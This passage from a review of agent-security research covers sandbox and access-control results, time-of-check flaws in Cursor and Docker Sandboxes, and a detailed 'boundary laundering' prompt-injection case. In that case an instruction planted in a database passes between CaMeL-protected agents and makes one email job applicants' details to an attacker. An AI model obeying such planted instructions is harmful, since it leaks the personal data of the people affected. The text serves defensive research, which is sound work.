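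The published results are hard to use when choosing a defence because they come from different tests. One access-control system cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0% under a strict policy, and one sandbox intercepted every high-risk command in its own evaluation. These results don't show which system would stop more attacks or whether a developer would benefit from using both.

A separate group of papers studies time-of-check to time-of-use flaws, in which a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program acts as though the check still applied. Cursor, for example, kept trusting an approved MCP server after the server's command had changed. OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which blocked one kind of network traffic when it created a sandbox's network but did not restore the block after Docker restarted.

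Rashidi traces many such problems to authorisation that a system checks once and never again. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends a remedy from 1975 called complete mediation, under which a system checks every access. Docker's proxy already checked every request, but the check would have worked if it had compared the destination with the one the developer had approved.

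Re-checking takes some time and may produce more approval prompts. It also can't completely remove the problem, because something may change just after the last check. In a 66-task benchmark that Rashidi describes, combining three defences reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw only from 12% to 8%.

Another gap in the research is that enforcement systems assume whoever wrote the policy was honest and made no mistakes. In the Docker case, the proxy took its list of destinations from the kit, so the attacker could write part of the policy. Rashidi infers most of these gaps from papers that don't cite or test one another, and acknowledges that he may have missed relevant work. But the flaws in Docker Sandboxes suggest that the separation matters in practice.

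### Two secure agents with a gap between them

A gap can open between defences that each work correctly, and CaMeL is an example. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator takes the user's request and delegates the work to a database agent, which can run queries, and a notification agent, which can send Slack messages and email.

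The user asks for a Slack message to Julie summarising all job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

The database agent fetches the records and stores them in a variable. Its privileged model never receives them, so the planted text can't change its plan. The orchestrator also treats the result as untrusted and keeps it from its own privileged model. Up to this point, CaMeL has worked as intended in both agents.

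The orchestrator then inserts the summary into a written request to the notification agent. CaMeL lets an agent trust its user, which here is the orchestrator. The notification agent's privileged model therefore reads the whole request, including the planted instruction, and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for this process, in which untrusted data becomes trusted as it passes from one agent to another.

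The agents ran without any of CaMeL's policies on tool calls. A policy based on where data came from might not have helped, because the notification agent would probably have treated the attacker's address as part of its user's request. A fixed list of permitted recipients would have stopped the email.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted data. A notification agent's privileged model, for example, would receive the instruction to send a summary to Julie, but not the summary itself. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

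The improvement from 0.2% to 0.0% is small but matters because an attacker who knows about the boundary can target it, as the Slack example shows. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask, the weakness exists in any system where one agent calls another as a tool and some tool returns untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL closes the gap but completes fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models they tested.
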